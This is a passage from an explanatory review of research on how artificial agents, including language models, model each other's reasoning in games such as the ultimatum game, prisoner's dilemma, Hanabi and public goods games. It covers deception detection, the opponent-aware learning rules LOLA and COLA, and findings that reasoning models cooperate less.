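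|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player who expects the column player to choose each column equally often plays Top in game 1 and Bottom in game 2. A ToM-0 column player who sees Top therefore infers game 1, chooses Middle and loses nothing. A ToM-1 row player exploits this inference by opening with Bottom in game 1, so the column player infers game 2, chooses Left and loses 4. The two players' rewards differed by 7 points on average.

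An agent that exploits opponents one layer shallower can itself be exploited by opponents one layer deeper. A ToM-2 column player, for example, expects the ToM-1 row player's bluff. When the row player chooses Bottom in game 1, the column player answers with Right and wins 2. The row player can't model such an opponent, so it treats the unexpected choice as noise and keeps losing.

### Detecting a deception without understanding it

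A shallow agent can't represent the plan behind a deeper agent's moves, but it can notice that its own predictions are failing. Alon and colleagues base their defence on this. In the ultimatum game, the receiver works as follows:

1. For each kind of sender it can model, it simulates many games up to the current round and records the offers and its own total reward.
2. It checks whether the actual offers look typical of that sender. One version of the check compares how often each offer occurs with how often it should. Another compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more than random ones, so a fake random sender that keeps making the same low offer stands out.
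3. It checks whether its actual total reward falls within the range of the simulated totals.
4. If a sender fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.
5. When no sender is left, the receiver concludes that it faces an opponent outside its model. It stops using its beliefs to plan and rejects every further offer.

The receiver also loses income in the last step, but the step works as a threat. The deeper sender can simulate the receiver, so it knows the receiver will carry out the threat. The sender also has to deviate at some point from the random sender it imitates, because a perfect imitation would give the receiver everything it expected.

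With the defence in place, the sender still posed as random, but it varied its offers more and kept the receiver's total from falling too low. The ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. But against the sender that wanted at least 0.1, the defence left the receiver's income roughly unchanged in some settings and cut it by more than half in others. The sender that wanted at least 0.5 would play only when the checks were loose.

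In the zero-sum game, Alon and colleagues gave the defence to the ToM-1 row player. Because the payoffs were hidden, the row player could check only the column player's moves. After detecting that the column player was ToM-2, it switched to the row with the best worst case. In game 1 that row is Top, which is also the honest choice. The column player's best response to Top is Middle, so both players got 0 in each round and the ToM-2 player lost its advantage.

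### False alarms and opponents that adapt

Some senders really are random. If strict checks lead the receiver to mistake one for a fake, it rejects offers that would have given it half a unit per round on average. These rejections don't change the sender's offers, because a random sender ignores them. Since the receiver never reconsiders a sender it has ruled out, every round brings another chance of a permanent mistake.

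The risk seems large even at the settings that produced the 40% reduction. At those settings, the reward check in the algorithm as published passes only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals, so a random sender would have about a 60% chance of failing it in any given round. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings and found that none was best against all the senders.

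An alarm may also have an innocent cause, such as the receiver starting with wrong assumptions about how selfish simple senders are, or an opponent making a careless move. Even a sender that gives more than expected can set off the reward check, unless the designer makes the check respond only to low totals.

A deeper opponent can also adapt to the defence. Alon and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. In their tests, the sender knew how the checks worked and could calculate how far it could go without triggering them. The defence therefore limits how much the sender can take but does not force it to be honest. The receiver could respond by reasoning more deeply, but this could start a resource-intensive arms race. The receiver could also learn from experience, although a clever opponent might then try to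 steer what it learns.

### Seeing strategy where there is none

*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) points out that an agent that underestimates its opponent's depth of reasoning may stop reasoning too soon. An agent that overestimates it may read a plan into chance or habit. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who doesn't return your wave. The friend may not have seen you, may have decided to ignore you, or may have followed you to that street in order to ignore you. Each explanation assumes that the friend thinks one layer deeper about you than the one before.

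They simulated this error in the same 12-round ultimatum game, with a ToM-2 receiver that expects senders to be either random or ToM-1. This receiver does well against a ToM-1 sender. It recognises that the sender is only imitating a random one and rejects low offers, so the sender takes it for a more demanding receiver and may raise its offers. But when the sender really is random, the ToM-2 receiver needs five rounds on average to recognise this, compared with two for a ToM-0 receiver, because the sender could be a ToM-1 sender imitating a random one.

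The receiver loses more from this error when the sender is simple and selfish. Such a sender opens with 0, whereas a ToM-1 sender posing as random opens with 0.1 to 0.4. The ToM-2 receiver therefore concludes that the low offers can't come from a ToM-1 sender and must be random. It accepts almost all of them, since bargaining with a random sender is pointless. But a simple selfish sender raises its offer only after a rejection, so the receiver never sees the evidence that would correct its mistake. A ToM-0 receiver would have rejected the first few offers and could have pushed later ones up to 0.5.

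This result arises partly because the receiver models only the random sender and senders exactly one layer below it, so it can't consider that a sender might be simple and selfish. A player in the cognitive hierarchy model considers every lower level, so it could keep that possibility open and reject an offer or two to test it. *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, a 2026 research summary by Alon, notes that such a model would still require a lot of computation. The summary lists the anomaly defence as a paper under review and treats matching reasoning depth to the opponent as an unsolved problem.

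The ToM-2 receiver suspected a trick only when it expected senders to choose precisely, because random-looking offers could then be deliberate. When Alon, Schulz and colleagues made all the non-random agents choose much less precisely, the receiver mistook random offers for those of an imprecise ToM-1 sender with modest demands. The researchers suggest that a similar process may contribute to paranoia in people, which would then come from reasoning too deeply about others rather than too little. Their evidence comes entirely from simulated agents.

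### Evidence from language models

In all these simulations, the researchers fixed each agent's depth in advance. Language models have no such setting, but Kader and Lee found that they differ in how deeply they appear to reason, so a model may well face an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does.

Several habits could make a language model easy to exploit. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium (2025)* compared six models with people in rock–paper–scissors and the prisoner's dilemma. The models used shortcuts similar to people's, but applied them more rigidly and adapted more slowly when conditions changed. Models from the same family also played alike, so an opponent that recognised the family could predict much of a model's play.

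*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play? (2026)* examined the internal states of models as they played games with hidden information. These states often contained useful information about the game that the models failed to use when choosing an action. Over repeated play, the models' beliefs became less consistent and responded too little to new evidence. The models also represented the first and latest moves better than those in between. A sender that opens generously and then cuts its offers would probably benefit from a receiver that gives too much weight to the first offer and reacts too little to later ones.

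There is less evidence that models overestimate how deeply their opponents reason. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models (2025)*, models played seven tournaments and wrote a short explanation for each of nearly 32,000 moves. They often guessed at the opponent's strategy, such as tit-for-tat. But the two other models that classified the explanations disagreed about what counts as modelling an opponent. One required an explicit guess about the opponent's strategy, while the other accepted any reference to the opponent's past moves.

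A preliminary experiment in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems (2025)* paired Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B with an opponent that defected at random at a fixed rate. The more often the opponent defected, the more often the model did too. Reciprocating gains nothing, because the opponent's moves don't depend on the model's. The model may have treated random defections as deliberate, or it may have copied the moves it saw without forming any view of the opponent. Excessive suspicion seems unusual, since the survey *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* concludes that models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest.

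People may overestimate how deeply language models reason. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games (2025)* tested this with guessing games like the two-thirds game, in versions where 0 is not automatically a safe choice. More participants guessed 0 against language models than against other people. Most who guessed 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason all the way to 0, and others expected them to be cooperative. Participants who were good at strategic reasoning were especially likely to guess 0. By Kader and Lee's estimates, though, 0 would probably have been too low against models of that generation.

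## Agents that learn while other agents learn

The simulated senders and receivers in the ultimatum game revised their beliefs during play, but researchers had fixed how they reasoned. Many artificial agents instead learn their strategies in training, by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards they receive. If two agents are both learning this way, each one's behaviour depends partly on what the other has just done.

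### Why naive learners defect

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. In each round, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. A strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round, and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round.

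Let θ¹ be the numbers that set Ana's five probabilities and θ² those that set Ben's. V¹(θ¹, θ²) is Ana's expected total reward, with later rounds counting slightly less. A naive learner treats the other's strategy as fixed, works out how small changes to its own would affect its reward, and takes a step in the most profitable direction:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁V¹

Here ∇₁V¹ is the gradient of Ana's reward with respect to her own numbers, and δ is the size of her step.

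Early in training, Ben cooperates more or less at random, whatever Ana did in the round before. Defecting raises Ana's payoff by 1 in every round and barely lowers her later payoffs, so she learns to defect. Ben learns the same, and once both nearly always defect, neither gains by cooperating alone. If Ben had started close to tit-for-tat, Ana's gradient would have pointed towards cooperation, but random starting points rarely lead to cooperation. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly what they would get from constant mutual defection.

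### Looking one learning step ahead

Learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, makes Ana consider what Ben is about to learn. She assumes that he is a naive learner, so his next step will be Δθ² = η∇₂V², where η is his step size. She then tries to increase V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), her reward after he has taken that step. His step depends on her strategy, so she can influence what he learns. For small steps, her update is

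Δθ¹ = δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V².

The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇₂V¹ measures how much Ana gains when Ben's strategy shifts, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how her strategy changes the direction in which he learns.

A simplified case shows how the second term can produce cooperation. Suppose Ben cooperates in a share *y* of rounds. Ana copies his last move with probability *r* and otherwise defects, so she cooperates in a share *ry*. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so their average rewards per round are

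V¹ = −2 + 2*y* − *ry* and V² = −2 + 2*ry* − *y*.

A naive Ana considers only that copying Ben more often lowers her payoff at a rate of *y*, so she lowers *r*. But Ben's gradient is 2*r* − 1, so he learns to cooperate more if she copies him more than half the time. LOLA therefore adds 2η(2 − *r*) to Ana's gradient, where η is the rate at which she thinks Ben learns. If *r* and *y* are both one half, her gradient is 3η − ½, so she learns to copy Ben more often if η is above one sixth. If η is below one sixth, she still drifts towards defection.

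In the full game, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of constant cooperation, and most learned tit-for-tat. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes this as showing that self-interested agents can reach the socially best outcome with the right learning rule. The agents in this test used tabular policies, which store a separate probability for each situation.

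Foerster and colleagues also tried a harder game, in which a red agent and a blue agent, both controlled by neural networks, collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. When the LOLA agents had to estimate each other's parameters from observed moves instead of reading them directly, the share fell to about 60%.

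The researchers then paired different learning rules in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives Ana's average reward per round.

| Ana's learning rule | Ben is naive | Ben uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

A player choosing between naive learning and LOLA does better with LOLA, whichever the other player uses. A second-order agent, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA, does worse than an ordinary LOLA agent even when that assumption is right. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a sender that reasoned more deeply than the receiver could exploit it. The LOLA results come from one game and one step size, and Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary that searches more widely than small gradient steps allow might exploit LOLA.

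### When both agents look ahead

If Ana and Ben both use LOLA, each assumes that the other is naive, and both are wrong. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, examined whether further layers solve this problem. They use losses, which agents try to reduce, instead of rewards. If *h*ⁿ is the step that an agent of order *n* takes, Ana's step at the next order is

*h*₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₁L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + *h*₂ⁿ),

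where α is the look-ahead rate, the speed at which she assumes that Ben learns. Order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA. Each order models the one below, as level-k players do, but if the steps approach a limit as *n* grows, agents that use the limiting step predict each other correctly.

The steps may not approach a limit as the order rises. In the Tandem game, Ana chooses a number *x* and Ben a number *y*. Her loss is (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and his is (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*, so each wants a high number of their own but a low total. Naive learners stop changing their numbers when the total is 1. At such a point, if α is 1, agents of orders 0, 1, 2 and 3 raise their numbers by 0, 4, 12 and 28, and each further order takes a larger step.

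If α is 0.1, the steps do approach a limit, but the limit does not restore the naive outcome. Solving the equations gives these resting points:

| Both agents | Total at which they stop | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA | 1.31 | 0.82 |
| Limit of higher orders | 1.17 | 0.40 |

Two LOLA agents push their numbers too high because each expects the other to give way. Predicting each other correctly only halves the loss.

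COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, looks for correct mutual predictions without climbing through the orders. Willi and colleagues call two update rules *f*₁ and *f*₂ consistent if, for every pair of strategies,

*f*₁ = −α∇₁L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + *f*₂) and *f*₂ = −α∇₂L²(θ₁ + *f*₁, θ₂).

Each agent's step then accounts for the step the other will actually take. COLA trains two neural networks to produce these steps by reducing the mismatch between the two sides of each equation. The table shows the squared mismatch in the Tandem game. A mismatch of 0 means perfect consistency.

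| Look-ahead rate | LOLA | Third order | Sixth order | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.000002 | Almost 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 0.66 | Almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 14.05 | 12.35 | Almost 0 |
| 1.0 | 128 | 512 | 131,072 | Almost 0 |

Higher orders therefore help only if the agents assume that their partners learn slowly enough.

Willi and colleagues proved that if the higher-order steps and their derivatives converge, the limit is consistent. They also proved that a game can have several consistent pairs of rules, so consistency alone doesn't determine how two agents should learn. Finally, they proved that consistent agents may still move away from stable resting points, such as those in the Tandem game. Earlier researchers described LOLA agents as "arrogant" for trying to shape their partners without adapting to their partners' attempts to shape them, and blamed LOLA's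 false assumption that the partner is naive. The third result shows that this behaviour can persist even when agents no longer make that assumption.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every method led to mutual defection at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, the higher-order steps diverged, while COLA agents earned close to the best joint reward. The mismatch at that rate was about 1 for COLA and 381 for fourth-order LOLA, so COLA's rules were much more consistent, but not fully so. Willi and colleagues call COLA's strategy a noisier relative of tit-for-tat in one place but say elsewhere that COLA does not find tit-for-tat.

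The look-ahead rate also mattered in a one-round ultimatum game, where a sender could offer to split $10 equally or keep $8. All the methods learned the unequal split at low rates, but only COLA reliably learned the equal split at a high rate. These are small two-player games, and COLA needs each agent's payoffs and parameters, which a competitor would rarely disclose.

### Playing Hanabi with strangers

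Agents that train together can also come to depend too much on each other. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own. They share a limited supply of hints, and each hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. The team scores by playing the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, up to a total of 25 points.

The usual training method is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) explain in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that the best self-play strategies often contain arbitrary conventions, or "handshakes". One pair might learn that a hint about red means "discard your oldest card", while another learns that it means "play your newest card". Suppose each training run randomly assigns one of two meanings to each of ten signals. Partners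 from the same run will always understand each other, but partners from different runs will agree on all ten signals only about once in a thousand pairings. A high score with a familiar partner is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do with an unfamiliar one.

An earlier remedy, Other-Play, stops agents from choosing incompatible conventions among equivalent options, such as which colour carries which meaning, but designers must identify these equivalences in advance. Cui and colleagues avoid this requirement by training agents in levels, each of which learns to play with the level below.

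If a level 0 agent gives hints at random, its hints contain no hidden message, so a level 1 agent learns to use only their literal meaning. For example, it plays a card when a hint proves that the card fits. This gives a level 2 agent a reason to give hints that identify playable cards. Because each level practises with the one below instead of a copy of itself, partners have less opportunity to invent a private code.

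The simplest way to build the ladder is to finish training each level before starting the next, but each level then practises with a single frozen partner and may learn to rely on its quirks. Cui and colleagues train all the levels at once, so each agent's partner keeps changing as the agent learns, which probably makes the agent less dependent on any one partner's habits. They report that agents trained this way performed competitively when paired with unfamiliar partners, including a bot designed to play like a human. Performance improved again when they trained another agent alongside the ladder as a best response to it.

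An agent at level 1 of the ladder has little reason to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to keep acting at random and not act on them. Off-belief learning, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, solves this problem. An agent interprets its partner's earlier moves as if a fixed policy, usually a random one, had produced them, but it assumes that from now on the partner will use the strategy they are both learning.

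Suppose that at the start of the game, Ben tells Ana that one of her cards is a 1. Ana infers nothing from his choice of hint, but she plays the card because any 1 can be played at that point. Ben can foresee this, so he has a reason to give the hint. But a red hint can't come to mean "discard your oldest card", because Ana always interprets it as if Ben had chosen it at random.

Since the result depends on the rules and the assumed past policy, separate training runs should arrive at similar strategies. However, partners who read hints literally can convey less than partners with a well-practised code. Designers can make up some of the difference by repeating the procedure with the newly learned strategy as the assumed past policy. Agents can then infer something from a partner's choice of hint, and agents from separate runs should still draw similar inferences.

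### Learning an opponent during play

These methods change an agent's parameters over many training games. Language-model agents usually adapt with fixed parameters, changing their behaviour because the prompt contains a growing record of play. Researchers still develop ways to train agents for cooperation, such as Advantage Alignment (Duque et al., 2025). But Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that competing developers can't realistically put all their agents through the same additional training. Kang instead asks what agents can learn about each other during a single repeated game.

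Ben's actions may change as he learns, but the rule that turns each history of play into his next action can stay the same. Ana can try to discover that whole rule, including how Ben learns. In Kang's procedure, she gives each strategy on a list a probability and updates these probabilities after every round. She then draws one strategy at random according to the probabilities and plays a best response to it for the rest of the game, repeating the process as new evidence arrives.

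Once she is nearly sure which strategy she faces, she loses little by relying on a single draw. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and *p*ⱼ is the probability of strategy *j*, she loses on average at most 1 − Σ*p*ⱼ² compared with a best response to the whole set of possibilities. The maximum is 0.18 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 when they are 99% and 1%.

Kang proves that if all the agents use this procedure, play almost certainly comes as close as desired to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, and stays that close. The main version relies on these assumptions:

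- The game continues indefinitely, everyone sees all past actions, and each agent knows the payoffs.
- The game does not belong to a class in which learning and best responding can conflict. This condition excludes games such as rock–paper–scissors.
- Each agent's list contains the opponent's true strategy, with a probability above zero.
- Play eventually rules out every listed strategy that would call for a different response.
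- Agents carry out the plans they select.

The third assumption is hard to satisfy when the opponent is also learning. For example, a list containing only tit-for-tat and constant defection omits an agent that draws a strategy from a list and responds to it. To include such an agent, Ana's list would have to describe Ben's learning procedure, which depends on his list of possible procedures for her. This resembles the problem that led Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi to limit how deeply their agents could model each other. The theorem also sets no limit on how long learning takes. A second version, in which agents must learn their own payoffs from noisy private rewards, requires similar assumptions about a list of possible payoffs.

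The equilibrium that agents reach may still be constant mutual defection. Kang separately proves that, under similar conditions, agents that predict only the opponent's next move and respond to it end up in an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection. Like naive learners, these agents ignore how their own choice affects what the other does later.

Kang tested three procedures on pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model. In the first, the model chose a move with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move before choosing its own. The third approximated the procedure in the proof. The model inferred which of the listed strategies the opponent was using, and software simulated possible replies to find the best one. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each of five games. The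 table shows how often play in the prisoner's dilemma met three standards in rounds 190 to 200.

| Standard | Direct answer | Predict next move | Infer strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either mutual cooperation or mutual defection | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperation as the prompt described | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| The same, with payoffs unknown | 0% | 15% | 72.7% |

The first standard is easy to meet, because it counts constant defection as a success. For the other two, the prompt described a cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. The results show that an agent which infers strategies and plans ahead can keep cooperating once it has good reason to expect cooperation from its opponent, but not that two agents would find a cooperative strategy on their own. The success also depends on the software that ran the simulations, a planning tool that an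 ordinary language-model agent may lack.

### Investors in a fund run

Expectations about others can matter even if nobody gains by exploiting them. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *Ex Machina*, a preliminary draft, compared two kinds of artificial investor in a model of a run on a mutual fund. Thirty investors each decide whether to redeem a share now for 1 or wait. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who redeem, so each redemption leaves less for those who wait. If *n* of the fund's 50 shares are redeemed, waiting pays on average

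2θ × [50 − *n*(1 + λ)] / (50 − *n*),

where θ, from 0 to 1, measures economic conditions and λ measures how costly it is to sell assets early.

Suppose λ is 0.25. Every investor should redeem if θ is below 0.5 and wait if it is above about 0.76. Between these values, the investors face a kind of stag hunt. At θ = 0.6, waiting pays 1.2 if everyone waits but only about 0.79 if the other 29 redeem.

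The first kind of investor uses Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. For each range of θ, it estimates what redeeming and waiting pay. It usually chooses the option with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random. It then moves the estimate for the chosen option a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. Like a ToM-0 agent, it treats the other investors as part of the environment.

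After 500,000 rounds, Q-learning investors in a fund that held shares had generally settled on the same action. In the middle range of θ, where theory allows two equilibria, they converged on one. They redeemed when θ was below about 0.56, the value above which waiting pays more if every other investor is equally likely to redeem or wait. As a result, they redeemed at some values of θ where all of them would have gained by waiting.

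Q-learning investors behaved much worse in a fund that held bonds, which paid the full return of 2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The average return was the same as for shares, but the investors often redeemed even when θ was above 0.8 and waiting was better whatever the others did. A single Q-learning investor with no other active investors made the same mistake, so misjudging others cannot be the main cause. The update rule may explain it. If θ is 0.8 and an investor correctly values waiting at 1.6, five payoffs of zero in a row reduce its estimate to about 0.94. Redeeming for a guaranteed 1 then looks better, so the investor rarely waits again and has few chances to correct its estimate.

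The second kind of investor used a small OpenAI language model, either GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. Their choices did not depend on whether the fund held shares or bonds. When early sales cost little (λ = 0.05), o3-mini investors with no record of earlier rounds redeemed when θ was below about 0.51 and waited when it was above, which is close to the best outcome for the group. When λ was 0.35, they all redeemed when θ was below about 0.60, and some redeemed at values up to about 0.85.

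Anand and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of investor to the language models' reasoning. But the two groups also had different information. The prompts gave the language models the payoff formula and the current value of θ, while the Q-learning investors had to estimate payoffs from experience. The researchers recommend that regulators stress-test AI investors in groups instead of one at a time. For the bond fund, however, testing a single Q-learning investor would have revealed most of the problem.

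## Whether longer reasoning makes language models less cooperative

Anand and colleagues thought that reasoning helped their language-model investors avoid a run on the fund, which benefited the whole group. But several researchers have found that in social dilemmas, models that reason at length cooperate less and earn less as a group. These models may be reasoning more deeply about one another and so coming closer to the idealised player, but a model can also decide to defect without considering anyone else.

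### Public goods games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play one round of a public goods game in groups of four. Each player either kept all of its money or put it all into a shared pot, which the game doubled and divided equally. A contributed dollar returned only 50 cents to the player who gave it, so a player always earned more by keeping its money. But if all four contributed, each doubled its money.

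Li and Shirado compared a standard model and a reasoning model from each of three developers, running 100 trials per game. They also used the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no choice.

| Standard model → reasoning model | Share given away, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
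| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| V3 → R1 (DeepSeek) | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |

A reasoning model differs from its standard counterpart in its training as well as in how much it writes before answering, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning in GPT-4o alone. Cooperation fell from 96% with no intermediate steps to 33% with fifteen, and most of the drop came with the first five or six. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by about 58%. But the content of the steps may matter as much as their number. GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in Li and Shirado's example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

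In another experiment, groups of four made up of different mixes of GPT-4o and o1 played for ten rounds. Groups with only GPT-4o kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups with only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less. o1 began to cooperate more, but not enough to offset the decline in GPT-4o's cooperation.

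In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had each agent choose between two groups at the start of every round. Members of one group could spend tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. The other group had no rewards or punishments. After choosing, agents contributed to a pot that grew by 60%. Llama 3.3 70B, a standard model from Meta, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average and chose the group with rewards and punishments up to 99% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and chose that group 28% of the time.

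All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

### Defecting without thinking about others

In Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods game and prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the others do, so a model can defect without reasoning about them. The dictator game shows this more clearly. The other player makes no choice, so there is nothing to predict, yet all three reasoning models gave away less than their standard counterparts. They may have compared the payoffs more carefully or put more weight on their own earnings.

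In the game with sanctions, thinking about others might have raised contributions, since a player who expects the group to punish free-riders has a reason to contribute. One o1-mini agent instead noted that the others had contributed around 10 tokens and concluded that it would gain most by contributing nothing. Without sanctions, that conclusion holds whatever the others contribute, so the agent didn't need to predict their contributions to reach it.

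### Ten rounds with a known end

A repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds is a better test, because the backward argument requires one more layer of belief for each earlier round. In a ten-round game, a player who follows the argument for *n* steps defects from round 11 − *n* onwards.

The prediction of constant defection applies only if the players know when the game ends. Pechon-Elkins and Chun at first compared this prediction with their models' cooperation rates, which stayed between 89% and 95%. They withdrew the comparison because they had never told the models how many rounds there would be.

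In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) did state the number of rounds. The study covered 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often three models cooperated in the first and last of ten rounds, and how they responded to the opponent's previous move.

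| Model | Round 1 | Round 10 | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% | 2% | 1% |

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games.

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round nine and fell to zero in round ten. Defecting in the last round requires only the first of the ten reasoning steps that lead the idealised player to defect in round one, and that step requires no belief about the opponent. Affonso suggests that the model was building a reputation, as in the theory of Kreps and colleagues. The Gemini 3 models did mention trust and reputation in their written reasoning until round nine.

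There are simpler explanations. Gemini 3 Pro's opponents were fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. The model may also have learned from its training data that players defect in the last round.

Games between copies of the same model would be more informative. If Gemini 3 Pro expected its partner to defect in round ten, one more layer of reasoning should lead it to defect in round nine. Affonso had models play each other only in a group of 16, mostly cheaper ones, so his data can't show whether the strongest models would defect earlier against copies of themselves.

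Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in round ten, even though defecting would have earned it more points. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may have made cooperation a goal in itself, and the model's reasoning included appeals to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. He also acknowledges that the model may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation.

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation may have fallen from nearly 100% to 57% mostly because it kept copying its opponents, rather than because the game was ending. It nearly always cooperated after its opponent had cooperated and rarely did so after a defection. If those rates held in the last round too, 57% would mean that about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine. The figures are also imprecise, because the strongest models played each fixed strategy only once per game.

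In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 also differed from one another in the last round. All three now have successors, as do the leading models in Affonso's study.

### The centipede game with reasoning switched off

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, tested eight models on a six-move centipede game. They switched off the models' reasoning and measured how likely each model was to take or pass at each move. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. A player who takes gets three quarters of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. Ana moves first and Ben moves last. If Ben passes at the last move, both players get nothing in one version of the game and equal shares in the other. Ben earns more by taking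 in either version, so backward induction leads Ana to take her 30 points at the first move.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 passed at every move in the version with equal shares. Limited depth can't explain its pass at the last move, where Ben can see that taking pays more and has no later move to consider. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the pot from the third move onwards. Both models ran without reasoning, so longer reasoning can't have caused the difference.

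Taking the pot early is also weak evidence of backward induction. GPT-5.4 Nano and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B took it at most moves, much as the idealised player would, but each passed a comprehension test about the game less than 23% of the time. Most of the models also played similarly in both versions, while people played differently when the ending changed.

Saponara and colleagues changed how cooperatively the models played, without additional reasoning, by giving them a preference. The prompt listed choices the model had supposedly made earlier about dividing points with another participant, and told it to act accordingly. At every move but one, the more generous those choices were, the less likely the models were to take the pot. The exception was the last move in the version of the game where a final pass leaves both players with nothing, so even a generous player has a reason to take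 the pot.

### Longer histories

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how models behave when they have more past rounds to reason about. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The researchers told them that there was a 99% chance of another round and showed them between 0 and 80 previous rounds. They tested seven open-weight models on four games, and in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models saw more history. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw two past rounds, but in 21% when it saw 80. Backward induction can't explain this decline, because the game has no known last round.

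The content of the history seems to matter more than its length. In a trust game, where a player profits from handing over money only if the partner returns enough of it, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with made-up cooperative rounds. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way.

Cooperation often declined more with longer histories when the models reasoned in writing than when they gave only their decisions. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated without written reasoning but cooperated only 7% of the time with it. This case exaggerates the usual effect because Liu and colleagues selected the game that was hardest for each model. They suggest that a model reasoning in writing devotes more text to listing past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

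But reasoning can also support cooperation. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on examples of reasoning from the public goods game that looked ahead to long-term benefits. They then tested it with 80 rounds of history:

| Game | Cooperation before training | Cooperation after training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
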